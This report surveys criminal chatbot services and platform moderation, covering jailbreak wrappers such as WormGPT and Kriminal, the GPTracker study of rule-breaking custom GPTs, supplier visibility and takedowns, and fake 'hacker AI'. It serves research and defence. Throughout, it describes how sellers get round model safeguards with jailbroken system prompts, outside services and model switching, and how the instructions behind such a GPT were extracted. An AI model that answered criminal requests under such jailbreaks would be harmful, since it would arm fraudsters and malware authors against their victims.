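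OpenAI's routine retirement of old models had a clearer effect. When it withdrew Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 on 4 January 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT all stopped working. These three and EscapeGPT had been the four best services at producing code that compiled. EscapeGPT had closed without giving a reason, and BadGPT's website had also shut down. Of the nine services tested, only CodeGPT, MakerGPT, XXXGPT and FreedomGPT still worked in March 2024, and none of them had produced code that compiled more than 29 per cent of the time.

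Retiring the OpenAI models stopped these services because they relied on models that answered without a jailbreak, and sellers couldn't run those models themselves without published weights. A seller could in principle have switched to a newer OpenAI model, but would then have needed a jailbreak. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT had charged a one-time fee upfront, so their sellers had little reason to switch. FreedomGPT wasn't vulnerable to a retirement because its model could be downloaded.

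In March 2024, 24 of the 25 listings were still online, including those for services that no longer worked. The storefronts for WormGPT, XXXGPT and BLACKHATGPT were still open in June 2024, ten months after WormGPT's original seller had quit. They used ordinary commercial companies for web hosting and cryptocurrency payments, and Lin and colleagues urge those companies to take more responsibility. By then, the researchers had also noticed seven newer services on the same forums but did not test them.

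### Moderation on Poe and FlowGPT since then

Poe's policy in 2023 banned illegal activities and security violations, but Poe did not enforce it reliably. The seller of XXXGPT kept a free demonstration on the platform from July 2023 until at least March 2024.

Poe's current *Usage Guidelines* (2025) are more specific. They ban attempts to generate malware or phishing attacks, or to get around the safety protections of Poe or of the models behind its chatbots. Anyone who builds a chatbot on Poe must also follow the policies of the company whose model it uses, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Poe can delete a chatbot or its owner's account for breaking any of these rules, or for creating a risk to Poe or other users.

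These rules allow Poe to act but don't require it to. ConductAtlas, a tracker of online contracts, reports in *Quora may remove bots at sole discretion* that 262 of the 352 platforms it follows have a comparable clause. Quora also disclaims responsibility for what users build (ConductAtlas, *Quora takes no responsibility for user bots*). Research on AI products in general offers little help in determining how often Poe removes chatbots for misuse. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the written policies of 14 consumer AI tools comprehensive, but noted that little was known about how moderation performs for actual users.

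FlowGPT was the more permissive platform in 2023. It offered Pygmalion-13B without clear guidance on its use, and Lin and colleagues criticised the platform for failing to set or enforce usage rules. According to a TechCrunch article, *FlowGPT is the wild west of GenAI apps* (2024), users could report an offending app to a community manager for review, and FlowGPT's switch for hiding sensitive content was ineffective.

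FlowGPT has since had a written content policy. According to *FlowGPT Review*, an undated article promoting the competing product Skywork AI, the policy prohibits hate, threats, content involving minors, encouragement of illegal activity, and instructions for self-harm. It allows sexual material if the creator labels it, and creators who don't may be banned. The review found little public documentation of how FlowGPT handles reports or decides what to remove.

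Some of the restraint on FlowGPT has come from the model companies instead. When TechCrunch's reporter switched FlowGPT apps from ChatGPT to other models, many of the apps stopped working. In some cases the new model wasn't capable enough, and in others its safeguards blocked the prompt.

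## Rule-breaking custom GPTs in OpenAI's store

Poe and FlowGPT mostly carry chatbots that run on other companies' models. OpenAI has more control over the builders in its GPT Store because it makes the model, runs the store and writes the rules. It introduced custom GPTs in November 2023, and users made more than three million of them in the first two months. The store opened on 10 January 2024, and some GPTs that broke the rules appeared there within two days.

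### What a builder can change

Building a GPT takes no programming, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs*. The builder writes instructions, which serve as the system prompt, and can add example questions for users to click. A builder with some technical skill can also define "actions", which connect the GPT to an external service.

When a user asks a question, ChatGPT loads the builder's instructions and determines whether to use a tool. If so, it sends the tool a request and uses the result to write an answer. ChatGPT may prompt the user for approval before sending information to an outside service, but OpenAI does not audit what such services do with the data.

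These settings only give the model more to read or more places to look. They don't change its parameters, the filters or the monitoring. A builder also can't keep a particular model. When OpenAI withdraws one from ChatGPT, it switches the affected GPTs to a similar current model, and it withdrew GPT-4o and several others in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*. The withdrawal of the old Davinci models stopped WolfGPT and Evil-GPT completely. A custom GPT keeps running after such a change, but any jailbreak in its instructions then has to work on a model its builder may never have tried it on.

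Builders can get around refusal training by connecting a custom GPT to an outside service that supplies material the model would decline to write. This material still passes through ChatGPT before it reaches the user, so OpenAI has a chance to catch it.

### The checks before and after publication

OpenAI described how it moderates GPTs in a report for 2024 required by the EU's Digital Services Act. It runs automated checks when a builder first makes a GPT shareable and again when the builder submits it to the store. These checks screen for harms such as harassment, self-harm and violence, and for GPTs that pose as known brands. Human investigators search for particular kinds of abuse, including scams, and users can report a GPT they think breaks the rules. OpenAI can then keep the GPT off the store's front page, remove it from the store, or block it for everyone except its builder. Builders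 who repeatedly break the rules can lose their accounts.

According to OpenAI, a builder may have to verify a name or web domain before publishing a GPT, and every public action needs a link to a valid privacy policy. A builder whose GPT fails a check can edit it and try again, or appeal. During an appeal, the builder can usually keep using the GPT privately but can't edit or share it, according to OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing*.

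The checks also stop GPTs that break no rules. In a forum post, *False-flag of GPT and unfair removal of GPT from GPT store*, one builder complained that OpenAI had flagged a currency-trading GPT for hate or violence. OpenAI reinstated it a few days later. In another thread, *Appeal process for GPT publication now takes painfully long and changed*, builders reported waiting weeks without an answer. These individual complaints don't show how often the checks go wrong.

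### GPTracker's count

The best evidence on what got past the checks is *GPTRACKER*, a study that Shen, Shen and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. The store's front page showed only about 200 GPTs, so the researchers searched the store for each of the 10,000 most common English words. They did this 16 times, once every two weeks from 26 March to 23 October 2024, and collected 755,297 GPTs. If a GPT dropped out of the results, they visited its page to check whether it still existed.

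They then gave GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, a table of OpenAI's rules and each GPT's name, description and example questions. The model scored how likely the GPT was to break each rule, from 0 to 1. The researchers ran this three times, averaged the scores and kept every GPT that reached 0.70. They had chosen that threshold using 459 hand-labelled examples. At 0.70, the model caught 83 per cent of the rule-breakers in those examples, and 74 per cent of the GPTs it flagged did break a rule.

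This left 3,166 GPTs, and two of the researchers read the public details of each. They counted a GPT as "misused" only if both agreed that it broke the rule in question. The final list had 2,051 misused GPTs by 1,634 builders in ten forbidden categories. The largest categories were illegal activity (710 GPTs), fraud (544), and economic harm (338). The researchers also looked for GPTs offering child sexual abuse material and found none.

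The 2,051 GPTs make up about 0.27 per cent of the total, which is a lower bound. Builders normally put a jailbreak in the instructions, which the researchers couldn't see, so they would have missed any GPT with an innocent name and description. They also dropped every case where the two reviewers disagreed. The 459 test examples came only from GPTs that had scored at least 0.5, so the 83 per cent catch rate doesn't account for rule-breaking GPTs that scored lower.

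Shen and colleagues checked a random sample of 120 GPTs that the model had classified as compliant and found no rule-breakers. But a sample that small cannot rule out a rate of up to about 2.5 per cent, or nearly 19,000 more rule-breaking GPTs. When they searched the GPTs classified as compliant for the word "jailbreak", they found four rule-breakers that the model had missed.

The 2,051 GPTs include sports-betting advisers and many that rewrite AI-generated text to evade detection software, because OpenAI's rules at the time covered gambling, political campaigning and academic dishonesty. Only 148 were in the malware category, so most are very different from WormGPT. The study doesn't report how many contained a jailbreak.

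Most of the misused GPTs had few users. They averaged 361 conversations each, or about 740,000 in total, and roughly 300,000 of these were with a single GPT for disguising AI-written text, which ranked 18th in the store's writing category. More than nine in ten of the builders had made only one misused GPT, but one builder made 97 in four hours on the day after the store opened, all for getting past AI detectors.

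### What the GPTs did when asked

The researchers wrote a browser extension that clicked GPTs' example questions and recorded the answers, along with the normally hidden messages between the model and its tools. OpenAI limited each of the researchers' four paid accounts to 40 questions every three hours. At that rate, asking every GPT in the store one question would have taken four to six years, so they tested only the 1,314 misused GPTs that came with example questions. This produced 4,579 conversations.

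Of these GPTs, 79.91 per cent answered at least one question without any tool, using only the model and the builder's instructions. About 28 per cent used one of OpenAI's tools at least once. Twenty-two GPTs, in 49 conversations, called only an outside service. The table shows how often the GPTs answered in each case, as judged by GPT-4, another OpenAI model.

| Forbidden category | Misused GPTs | Average conversations per GPT | Answered, no tools | Answered, OpenAI's tools | Answered, outside service |
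|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 710 | 361 | 77% | 82% | 100% |
| Fraud | 544 | 578 | 59% | 72% | 67% |
| Economic harm | 338 | 172 | 77% | 92% | 64% |
| Pornography | 174 | 521 | 78% | 79% | 100% |
| Physical harm | 156 | 57 | 73% | 76% | – |
| Malware | 148 | 252 | 84% | 90% | – |
| Hate speech | 123 | 129 | 46% | 47% | – |
| Privacy violation | 50 | 116 | 58% | 67% | – |
| Political lobbying | 26 | 59 | 82% | 81% | – |
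| Government decisions | 8 | 95 | 94% | – | – |

A dash means there were too few conversations to give a rate. The GPT counts add up to more than 2,051 because some GPTs broke more than one rule.

Shen and colleagues emphasise the result for illegal activity, where GPTs that called outside services answered 100 per cent of the time, compared with 77.19 per cent for those without tools, a difference of 22.81 percentage points. This result is based on very few conversations, because the 49 with outside services were spread over four categories. For economic harm, the GPTs that used outside services answered less often than the others, mainly because the connections failed. For illegal activity, a second automated judge rated the answers from GPTs using outside services slightly less harmful than the rest, at 3.07 on a five-point scale compared with 3.32.

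An outside service can still matter, as one GPT shows. Its builder connected it to a Japanese seller of adult videos, and it displayed the seller's material inside ChatGPT. The model only had to pass on what the seller's computers supplied. OpenAI's own tools gave a smaller but more consistent advantage, raising the answer rate in eight of the nine categories the researchers could compare.

It is less clear how much the builders' instructions affected the answers, because the researchers put the same question to ordinary ChatGPT in only one example. Ordinary ChatGPT might well answer a request for betting tips, for instance. In the one comparison, a custom GPT answered a question about how to cross borders without legal permission, while the standard GPT-4o refused. The researchers got that GPT to reveal its instructions, which contained a well-known public jailbreak.

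### GPTs that advertised malicious websites

Some GPTs displayed malicious web domains. Builders could show a verified website link on a GPT's page, and the researchers collected 26,275 domains from the GPTs' public details and checked them with VirusTotal. They counted a domain as malicious if at least four of the security products VirusTotal consults flagged it. Fifty domains, found on 446 GPTs, met that test. VirusTotal's labels associated 33 of them with phishing, 28 with malware and two with spam, with some domains carrying more than one label.

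One builder made 80 GPTs whose titles described ordinary tools, such as a coding helper and a logo designer, but which all displayed the same suspected malware site. Users had 139,435 interactions with GPTs linked to that site, though the researchers couldn't tell how many people clicked the link. Another builder used 21 GPTs to promote a supposed trading platform. The platform's link led to a domain that VirusTotal rated safe, but that domain forwarded visitors to a phishing site.

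A content check on a GPT's name and description is unlikely to catch these GPTs, because they may work exactly as described and the harm is on the website they link to. Shen and colleagues recommend that OpenAI scan the links and follow any redirects, which would take much less work than sending test questions to every GPT. Even if none of the 446 were among the 2,051 already counted, adding them would bring the share of problem GPTs to only 0.33 per cent.

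### What happened after the researchers reported them

On 11 September 2024 the researchers gave OpenAI a list of the 1,804 misused GPTs they had found by then. Two weeks later 1,316 of them (73 per cent) were gone, by far the largest wave of removals in the study, and more disappeared in the following rounds. The researchers reported another 247 on 12 November and had received no reply when they submitted their paper two days later.

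OpenAI can remove GPTs quickly once somebody identifies them. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found independent directories listing as many as 798,000 GPTs, but these directories send users to OpenAI's own pages, so a GPT that OpenAI blocks stops working everywhere at once. The number of removals also suggests that OpenAI largely agreed with the researchers' judgement. The remaining 488 may have been disagreements or just a backlog.

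The result reflects less well on OpenAI's review before publication. Many of the 1,804 GPTs had been in the store for months, and the researchers found them by using one of OpenAI's cheaper models to check names, descriptions and example questions. OpenAI could read all of that plus the hidden instructions. Its checks may have concentrated on other harms, since the examples it gives, such as harassment and violence, wouldn't obviously cover a GPT that disguises AI-written essays. But nobody outside OpenAI can work out what proportion of bad GPTs the checks stopped, because that requires knowing how many it turned away.

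Stricter automatic checks would also have blocked more legitimate GPTs. About a third of the 3,166 GPTs that the model flagged did not make the final list. Some of those wrongly flagged were games, fictional characters or tools for detecting scams. A store that used the same threshold without human reviewers would have received many more complaints like the one from the currency-trading builder. Human review seems manageable, since two people read all 3,166.

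The researchers found five builders who made a new misused GPT after OpenAI removed an earlier one. One of them created "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]" in May 2024. It disappeared around the end of July, and on 3 August the same builder published "Vortex GPT".

The researchers found only five of the 1,634 builders returning, and most misused GPTs had so few users that their builders had little to lose. But the researchers could only recognise builders who returned under the same account. They also had just two more rounds of data after the September removals, so the figures would miss anyone who waited longer than a month.

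### Other studies of chatbot stores

Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, collected 786,036 chatbots from six stores, including OpenAI's, Poe and FlowGPT. They found that 15,996, about 2 per cent, produced harmful content such as hate speech or extremism, and that people could use 616 for malware, phishing and similar purposes. The 2 per cent figure is more than seven times GPTracker's, but the two studies measured different things. Hou and colleagues included stores with looser rules, and they found chatbots on one of them, Character.AI, by searching for toxic words from their own dictionary, which would have turned up more harmful chatbots than a neutral search.

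Hou and colleagues found that 5,462 chatbots disappeared over five months, but thought only 132 had probably broken a policy. GPTracker likewise found that removals stayed low and steady until its researchers reported a list of chatbots. Both studies suggest that in 2024 the stores removed few rule-breaking chatbots unless an outsider complained.

GPTracker reports that Su and colleagues also reviewed 1,000 GPTs by hand in early 2024 and found eight misused ones. That rate, 0.8 per cent, is about three times GPTracker's 0.27 per cent. This fits the view that GPTracker's figure is too low, though the result depends on which GPTs Su's team picked and what it counted as misuse.

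In a more recent study limited to medical GPTs, *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) searched the store in January 2026 and found 6,233. They used an automated system to assess 1,500 of these against OpenAI's usage policies and judged 49.8 per cent to be in violation. The rate was 54.3 per cent among the 1,000 most popular and 33.6 per cent among the 250 least popular, so popularity is not evidence that a GPT follows the rules.

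The 49.8 per cent figure is not comparable with GPTracker's 0.27 per cent. Ogundoyin and colleagues set the pass mark with a statistical method that sorts scores into groups and will find a worse group in almost any collection. GPTracker also excluded medical advice from its categories because OpenAI's rules on it had become too vague.

The researchers' check of privacy policies is more reliable. OpenAI requires every public GPT with actions to link to a valid policy, but they could not open a policy for 57 per cent of the 170 medical GPTs with actions. Some of the links may have broken after publication. Either way, OpenAI had not enforced a simple rule that a program could check automatically, on GPTs that may send people's health questions to outside companies.

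### The store in late 2026

OpenAI is shutting down custom GPTs in stages. According to a note in the forum thread *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), personal accounts could no longer create or publish them by August 2026. Most large business customers lost that ability on 26 October. Most existing GPTs will stop working on 11 December, but some business customers have until February 2027. OpenAI's help pages give both the 11th and the 28th as the February date. Existing GPTs will work until their shutdown date, and builders with the right kind of account can still edit them.

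*Por que a OpenAI desistiu dos GPTs personalizados* (França, 2026) says that when a GPT becomes a plugin, its instructions become a "skill". Business customers get a migration tool, but OpenAI advises people with personal accounts to reorganise their material in plugins or private projects. Custom actions do not transfer and need rebuilding, according to the software vendor Pickaxe. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* warns that someone who can use a public GPT today may find its replacement unavailable.

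The retirement will probably remove more rule-breaking GPTs than any moderation campaign has, along with all the legitimate ones. Builders who want to continue have to move their instructions to a new format and get the result published again. Threads on OpenAI's developer forum from October 2026 mention identity checks, approvals and rejected plugins, so some review takes place. No study comparable to GPTracker has measured how well that review works.

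A new version of OpenAI's usage policies took effect on 20 November 2026, and services that pass on direct access to its models now need the company's approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026).

Enforcement has so far depended almost entirely on OpenAI's own decisions. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, which covers the GPT catalogue, states that EU governments sent the company no orders about illegal content that year. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the EU has since classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and that OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the stricter duties that follow. Because the EU classed ChatGPT as a search engine rather than an online platform, it is uncertain how much those duties will affect how OpenAI reviews plugins.

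## Kriminal, a storefront that resells access to Grok

Kriminal is a chatbot marketed to cybercriminals. Its seller rents each part of the service from a different company, whereas OpenAI controls every part of a custom GPT. In an analysis published on 19 August 2026, ThreatDown, the business arm of the security company Malwarebytes, concluded that the seller owns little beyond a website, a checkout page and a jailbreak, and that most of the answers come from xAI's model Grok. ThreatDown also argues that Kriminal is hard to remove because each supplier sees only its own part of the service.

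### What the seller offers

Anyone can find Kriminal's website through Google. It has a login button, a public price list and a cryptocurrency checkout, and its homepage promises answers without filters. Buyers can pay 10 cents a message or choose one of five monthly tiers. The per-message prices below are each tier's monthly price divided by its approximate message allowance, and the features come from SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026).

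| Tier | Price a month | Messages a month | Price per message | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREE | $0 | Limited | – | Standard mode |
| AGENT | $12.99 | About 200 | 6.5 cents | Adds a "conspiracy" mode |
| OPERATIVE | $34.99 | About 600 | 5.8 cents | Adds role-play, live web search and a code mode |
| SHADOW DEV | $59.99 | About 1,200 | 5.0 cents | Adds image generation |
| GHOST | $99 | About 1,800 | 5.5 cents | Adds four named agents |

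GHOST, the most expensive tier, costs more per message than SHADOW DEV. Its 1,800 messages would cost about $90 at the SHADOW DEV rate, so GHOST subscribers pay roughly $9 a month extra for the four agents.

Each agent is a persona with a speciality. PHANTOM traces money and assets, ARCHITECT researches software flaws and writes attack code, ORACLE analyses documents and legal texts, and WRAITH helps with social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) and building false identities. ThreatDown writes that the seller's engineers named the criminal intent in their code. The taglines for ARCHITECT and WRAITH support this, since they mention offensive code and identity construction. But ThreatDown infers "money laundering" from PHANTOM's tagline, which mentions only financial intelligence, money flows and asset tracing.

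Kriminal charges 55 to 90 cents extra for a dossier on a person or organisation, compiled from public sources, and 12 cents extra to trace a cryptocurrency payment. It also offers an API in the same format as OpenAI's, so customers can connect it to ordinary programming tools. In principle, a customer could build another storefront on top of Kriminal.

### What the service runs on

ThreatDown identified Kriminal's suppliers mainly from the site's JavaScript, the code that a website sends to every visitor's browser. The code listed three suppliers, each with a link to the billing page where Kriminal's operators top up their credit.

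The first was xAI, listed as the main engine for all chats and agents. The second was OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models through one account. Kriminal uses it to reach Mistral Large and Meta's Llama 3.3 for some of the specialist agents. The third was Tavily, which runs web searches for AI products. Elsewhere in the code, ThreatDown found that Kriminal offered Anthropic's Claude for long documents at 15 cents a message.

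Google Cloud hosts Kriminal's website, and Cloudflare handles the traffic between the site and its visitors. The web address also has a verification record from Replit, a service for building and publishing software. If the seller published the site through Replit, the seller's account may be with Replit instead of Google. NowPayments processes the cryptocurrency payments without checking buyers' identities. Let's Encrypt, a free service, issued the certificate that lets browsers connect securely.

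Kriminal's arrangement is common. ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (July 2026) sorts most products sold as criminal AI into jailbreak wrappers, resellers that mark up API access, and frauds that take the money and disappear. Kriminal is both a jailbreak wrapper and a reseller. In June, ThreatDown had mapped it alongside WormGPT, Xanthorox and a storefront called DadGPT, and found that they shared many suppliers. Ciancaglini and Sancho likewise report in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* that criminals still rely on jailbreaking commercial models.

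### How strong the evidence is

There is good evidence that Kriminal uses Grok. The list of suppliers was for the people who run Kriminal and pay its bills, so it wasn't advertising. When ThreatDown asked the chatbot to drop its persona and name its model, it answered Grok 4, made by xAI. It also named Tavily as its search provider and disclosed its system prompt, a single block of instructions meant to switch off the model's restrictions.

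ThreatDown treats these answers as only suggestive, because a seller can make a chatbot say anything. But this seller probably didn't program the chatbot to name Grok, because they had advertised Kriminal on a cybercrime network as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". The code shows that Kriminal does use someone else's API, and its system prompt is a jailbreak.

The code lists versions of Grok 3, but the chatbot called itself Grok 4. According to xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, xAI withdrew Grok 3 that day and began redirecting requests for it to Grok 4.3, so a seller who left the old name in the code would get answers from the newer model. The redirect also kept Kriminal from failing as WolfGPT and Evil-GPT did when OpenAI withdrew the models they used, although the jailbreak still had to work on Grok 4.3.

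This evidence is stronger than Simonovich's for the keanu version of WormGPT, which was mainly the chatbot's own answers, but it isn't proof. Code in a visitor's browser can still list suppliers the seller no longer uses, and it doesn't show what the seller's server sends to xAI, which only xAI's or the seller's records could confirm.

The evidence that Kriminal uses Claude is much weaker. Claude appears in the code under the label CIPHER, but the chatbot's answers did not confirm its use, and Anthropic was not among the three suppliers with a billing link. ThreatDown acknowledges that the code doesn't show how Kriminal gets access, but treats Claude's role as certain in its conclusions.

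The seller might reach Claude through OpenRouter, an Anthropic account or someone else's API key. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes a seller called CyberThreat who offered API keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, but nothing connects that seller to Kriminal. The model labelled CIPHER could also be a cheaper one.

The seller claims on its homepage that Kriminal has handled more than 18,400 messages and has more than 2,300 active users, or about eight messages each. Even at 15 cents each, the highest price for a single message, 18,400 messages would have brought in only $2,760. If all 2,300 users had the cheapest paid subscription, the seller would earn almost $30,000 a month. Most users are therefore probably on the free tier, unless the figures are invented or the message counter covers only a short period. The figures don't support ThreatDown's description of Kriminal as one of the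 most popular criminal AI tools.

ThreatDown's analysis identifies no victims and reports no tests of how Kriminal responds to requests for malware or phishing pages, so the homepage's claim to answer 99 per cent of questions is unverified. ThreatDown warns that Kriminal makes advanced AI available for $12.99 a month, but anyone can already rent Grok directly from xAI. Kriminal adds the jailbreak, and ThreatDown does not measure how often it works.

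### What each supplier can see

ThreatDown says that Cloudflare sees traffic and NowPayments sees payments, but neither sees what they are for. It concludes that removing Kriminal would take a dozen separate complaints, each about one part of the operation. The table shows what each supplier can and cannot see. The entries for xAI draw on *Security*, part of its developer documentation, which is published under the company's newer name, SpaceXSI. The entries for the other suppliers, apart from Cloudflare and NowPayments, are inferences from the service each one provides.

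| Supplier | What it can see | What it cannot see | What Kriminal loses if it withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Every request to Grok, including the system prompt, and every reply | Individual buyers, unless the seller labels them; requests to other models | Its main model |
| OpenRouter | Requests to Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 | Requests to Grok | Some specialist agents |
| Anthropic, if it supplies Claude | Requests to Claude | The seller's identity, if the key belongs to someone else | The option for long documents |
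| Tavily | Search queries | The conversation behind them | Live web search |
| Google Cloud, perhaps through Replit | The hosting account, the site's files and its activity | The site's purpose, unless somebody looks | The website, until the seller moves it |
| Cloudflare | Traffic between visitors and the site | What the traffic is for | Protection and speed, until the seller replaces it |
| NowPayments | Cryptocurrency payments | What the buyer bought; the buyer's identity | The checkout, until the seller replaces it |
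| Let's Encrypt | The web address | Everything that happens on the site | Its certificate, until another issuer supplies one |

ThreatDown's argument fits Cloudflare and NowPayments much better than it fits xAI. Kriminal sells Grok's answers to criminals' questions, and xAI handles both the questions and the answers. By default, xAI stores all API requests and replies for 30 days in case it needs to investigate abuse. The system prompt that ThreatDown obtained includes Kriminal's name, so xAI might be able to find the account with a simple text search.

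The seller could remove the name in minutes, much as keanu changed the WormGPT prompt within days. But xAI could also buy access to Kriminal, send a message containing a random phrase and search its records for it. This would cost about 10 cents and identify the account whatever the system prompt said. Anthropic could do the same to find out whether CIPHER is really Claude.

xAI offers some customers an arrangement under which it keeps no records, and for those customers it would have to detect the phrase as it arrived. The method also wouldn't identify Kriminal's buyers, but xAI could still close any account it had identified.

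The other suppliers can't read the conversations, but Kriminal's homepage publicly advertises that it sells unrestricted answers to criminals. Since August, they have also been able to read ThreatDown's map of Kriminal's connections. Each supplier sees only part of the operation, which may explain why none noticed Kriminal by chance, but it doesn't explain well why a supplier would fail to act after the connections were published.

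### What happened when suppliers shared information

Suppliers can also combine what they know, as they did against EvilTokens, a phishing service launched in February 2026. EvilTokens stole session tokens to get into people's email accounts, and its chatbot searched the inboxes for payments to divert and people to impersonate. It was a more complete criminal tool than Kriminal, but it also depended on outside companies. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*, describes its use of hosting companies, cloud services and AI tools, including several AI models.

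Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a non-profit that shares security information among health organisations, sued EvilTokens in US federal court. Acting on a court order on 15 September, Microsoft and its partners seized 50 websites and disabled more than 175 web domains (Kapko, 2026, *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud*). OpenAI and Cloudflare helped. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase traced about $1.1 million of EvilTokens' revenue through more than 1,000 deposits. Microsoft had given information about the administrators to London's Metropolitan Police, who arrested two men on 18 September and later released them on bail.

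The payment data was useful, even though a payment alone doesn't show what someone bought, because investigators who know which addresses belong to a service can add up its income and look for its customers. A payment company that sees only a small part of an operation can therefore contribute a great deal once another company supplies the rest.

Microsoft also had strong reasons to lead the effort against EvilTokens. Kapko reports that investigators linked the service to more than 12,000 compromised Microsoft customer inboxes, and that about 1,000 criminals had used it. They paid $1,500 to join and $500 for each renewal. Kriminal has no publicly known victims, and its own figures suggest that it earns very little. None of its suppliers has an obvious reason to pay for the investigation and lawyers that a similar effort would require.

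Even a successful operation may need repeating. Microsoft's *How a global coalition disrupted Tycoon* (2026) argues that removing one part of a criminal supply chain can have cascading effects, but its own example is mixed. In January 2026, Microsoft disrupted RedVDS, which rented cheap virtual computers to criminals. It still had to act against Tycoon 2FA, a phishing service that criminals used with RedVDS, in a separate operation announced in March. Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) describes tracking how criminals rebuild after a takedown, to slow them down and raise their costs.

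### Whether xAI could end Kriminal alone

xAI could cut off Kriminal's main model immediately by closing the right account. To keep it cut off, xAI would have to recognise the same seller under another name and get help from the other companies that now sell access to Grok. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, launched Grok 4.3 on its own platform on 15 June 2026, and Oracle sells access too. Requests made through Oracle run on xAI's platform, but xAI keeps no records of the data, according to Oracle's *Generative AI Service FAQ*. Searching xAI's stored records for a random phrase would therefore miss a seller who came through Oracle.

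The seller could also switch to another model. Kriminal already has an OpenRouter account and connections to Mistral Large and Llama 3.3, so the technical change might be small. The website, brand, customers and checkout would stay the same. Customers who use Kriminal's API might notice only that the answers are different.

Kriminal's answers would probably be worse if it switched to the versions of Mistral Large and Llama in its code, which both date from late 2024. Ram Varadarajan, head of the security company Acalvio, says in SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) that Kriminal should be judged by the model beneath the persona. By that standard, switching to either older model would be a serious downgrade. A newer hosted model could avoid this, but the seller would need a jailbreak that worked on it, and its provider could also close the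 account.

Cost is unlikely to stop the seller from switching to another model. The model guide *Grok 3 (retired)* gives Grok 4.3's September 2026 price as $1.25 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. If a typical message uses 3,000 input tokens, including the system prompt and earlier conversation, and 1,000 output tokens, xAI would charge about 0.6 cents for it, while Kriminal charges between 5 and 10 cents. The seller could pay five times as much for a replacement model and still cover the cost.

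That estimate leaves out hosting, payment fees and the free tier, and some requests cost far more. An input of 100,000 tokens, the length of a novel, would cost 12.5 cents, not counting the output. But the monthly message limits protect the seller from heavy users.

The seller could stop depending on model providers by running a modified copy of Llama 3.3 or one of the thousands of other modified models that ThreatDown counted on Hugging Face. The seller would then have to pay for computers, and would still depend on a web host and a payment service. Kriminal's advertisement would also become more accurate, because the product would no longer be a jailbreak on someone else's API.

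xAI could therefore make Kriminal worse and more troublesome to run, but probably couldn't end it if the seller were determined to continue. On the seller's own figures, though, the business may be too small to justify much determination. Repeated account closures might persuade the seller to give up even if none of them made the service impossible to run.

### What the suppliers have done since August 2026

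xAI's usage policy bans jailbreaks and reselling Grok's answers. But when ThreatDown published its analysis, xAI had not said publicly whether it had acted against Kriminal's accounts, according to SiliconANGLE. As of early December 2026, there is no public report that any of the suppliers has cut off Kriminal's access or that the service has closed.

This silence is only weak evidence that the suppliers did nothing, since companies can close accounts without announcing it. ThreatDown doesn't say whether it reported Kriminal to them before publishing. xAI has publicly pursued at least one user. In July 2026 it sued over the use of Grok to make child sexual abuse material, according to Masnick and Bode of the technology blog Techdirt. At the time, xAI was itself facing lawsuits over such images, which gave it a much stronger reason to act than Kriminal has given it.

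## What buyers of "hacker AI" receive

Kriminal's seller lied about where the answers came from, but customers probably got a powerful model. Some products sold as "hacker AI" offer much less. The best evidence is the leaked source code of one such service. Analysts at the Russian security company Positive Technologies examined it for a study with ITMO University, published at the start of December 2026.

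### The leaked code

Analysts found that a service sold as "hacker AI" ran an ordinary open-weight model from Mistral, according to *В даркнете обычные языковые модели продают под видом «хакерского ИИ»* (2026), an article from the Russian technology publisher Открытые системы. The model drew its answers from publicly available articles about cybersecurity, and its system prompt instructed it to portray an AI without restrictions. According to the same article, more than 4,000 people had registered with the service and about 200 had paid.

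The seller had also advertised automatic port scanning, which checks a computer for open network connections, and the generation of polymorphic viruses, which change their form to evade antivirus software. Neither function existed. The service actually retold public material, according to the Коммерсантъ newspaper report *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026).

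The study found sellers charging $60 to $700 for general-purpose models that they presented as special ones. CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) puts ordinary subscriptions at $20 to $50 a month. If each of the 200 customers paid $60 to $700 once, the seller took in $12,000 to $140,000.

Source code is better evidence here than a test of the finished product, because someone who reads it can usually tell whether a function is broken or never existed, and a tester who gets an error can't. Still, this is only one service, and the leaked code may be old or incomplete. Neither Открытые системы nor Коммерсантъ names the service, so the account is hard for anyone else to check.

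The published findings also don't show whether the model gave harmful answers. Asking a model to play an AI with no rules is one of the oldest jailbreaks, and Scientific American describes people using it on the first version of ChatGPT, so the seller's instruction may have worked some of the time. CNews listed Mistral-7B, a model small enough to run on a good home computer, among its article's keywords. If that was the model, buyers got a weak assistant even when the jailbreak worked.

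### Five other products

Research on five other products varies widely in depth. Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested the Xanthorox chatbot for the security company Trend Micro (*The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*), and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) adds findings from Google's own investigation. Simonovich studied Nytheon AI's website code, network traffic and data about its models (*Uncovering Nytheon AI*, 2025). *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes a test of Luciferus by Sophos.

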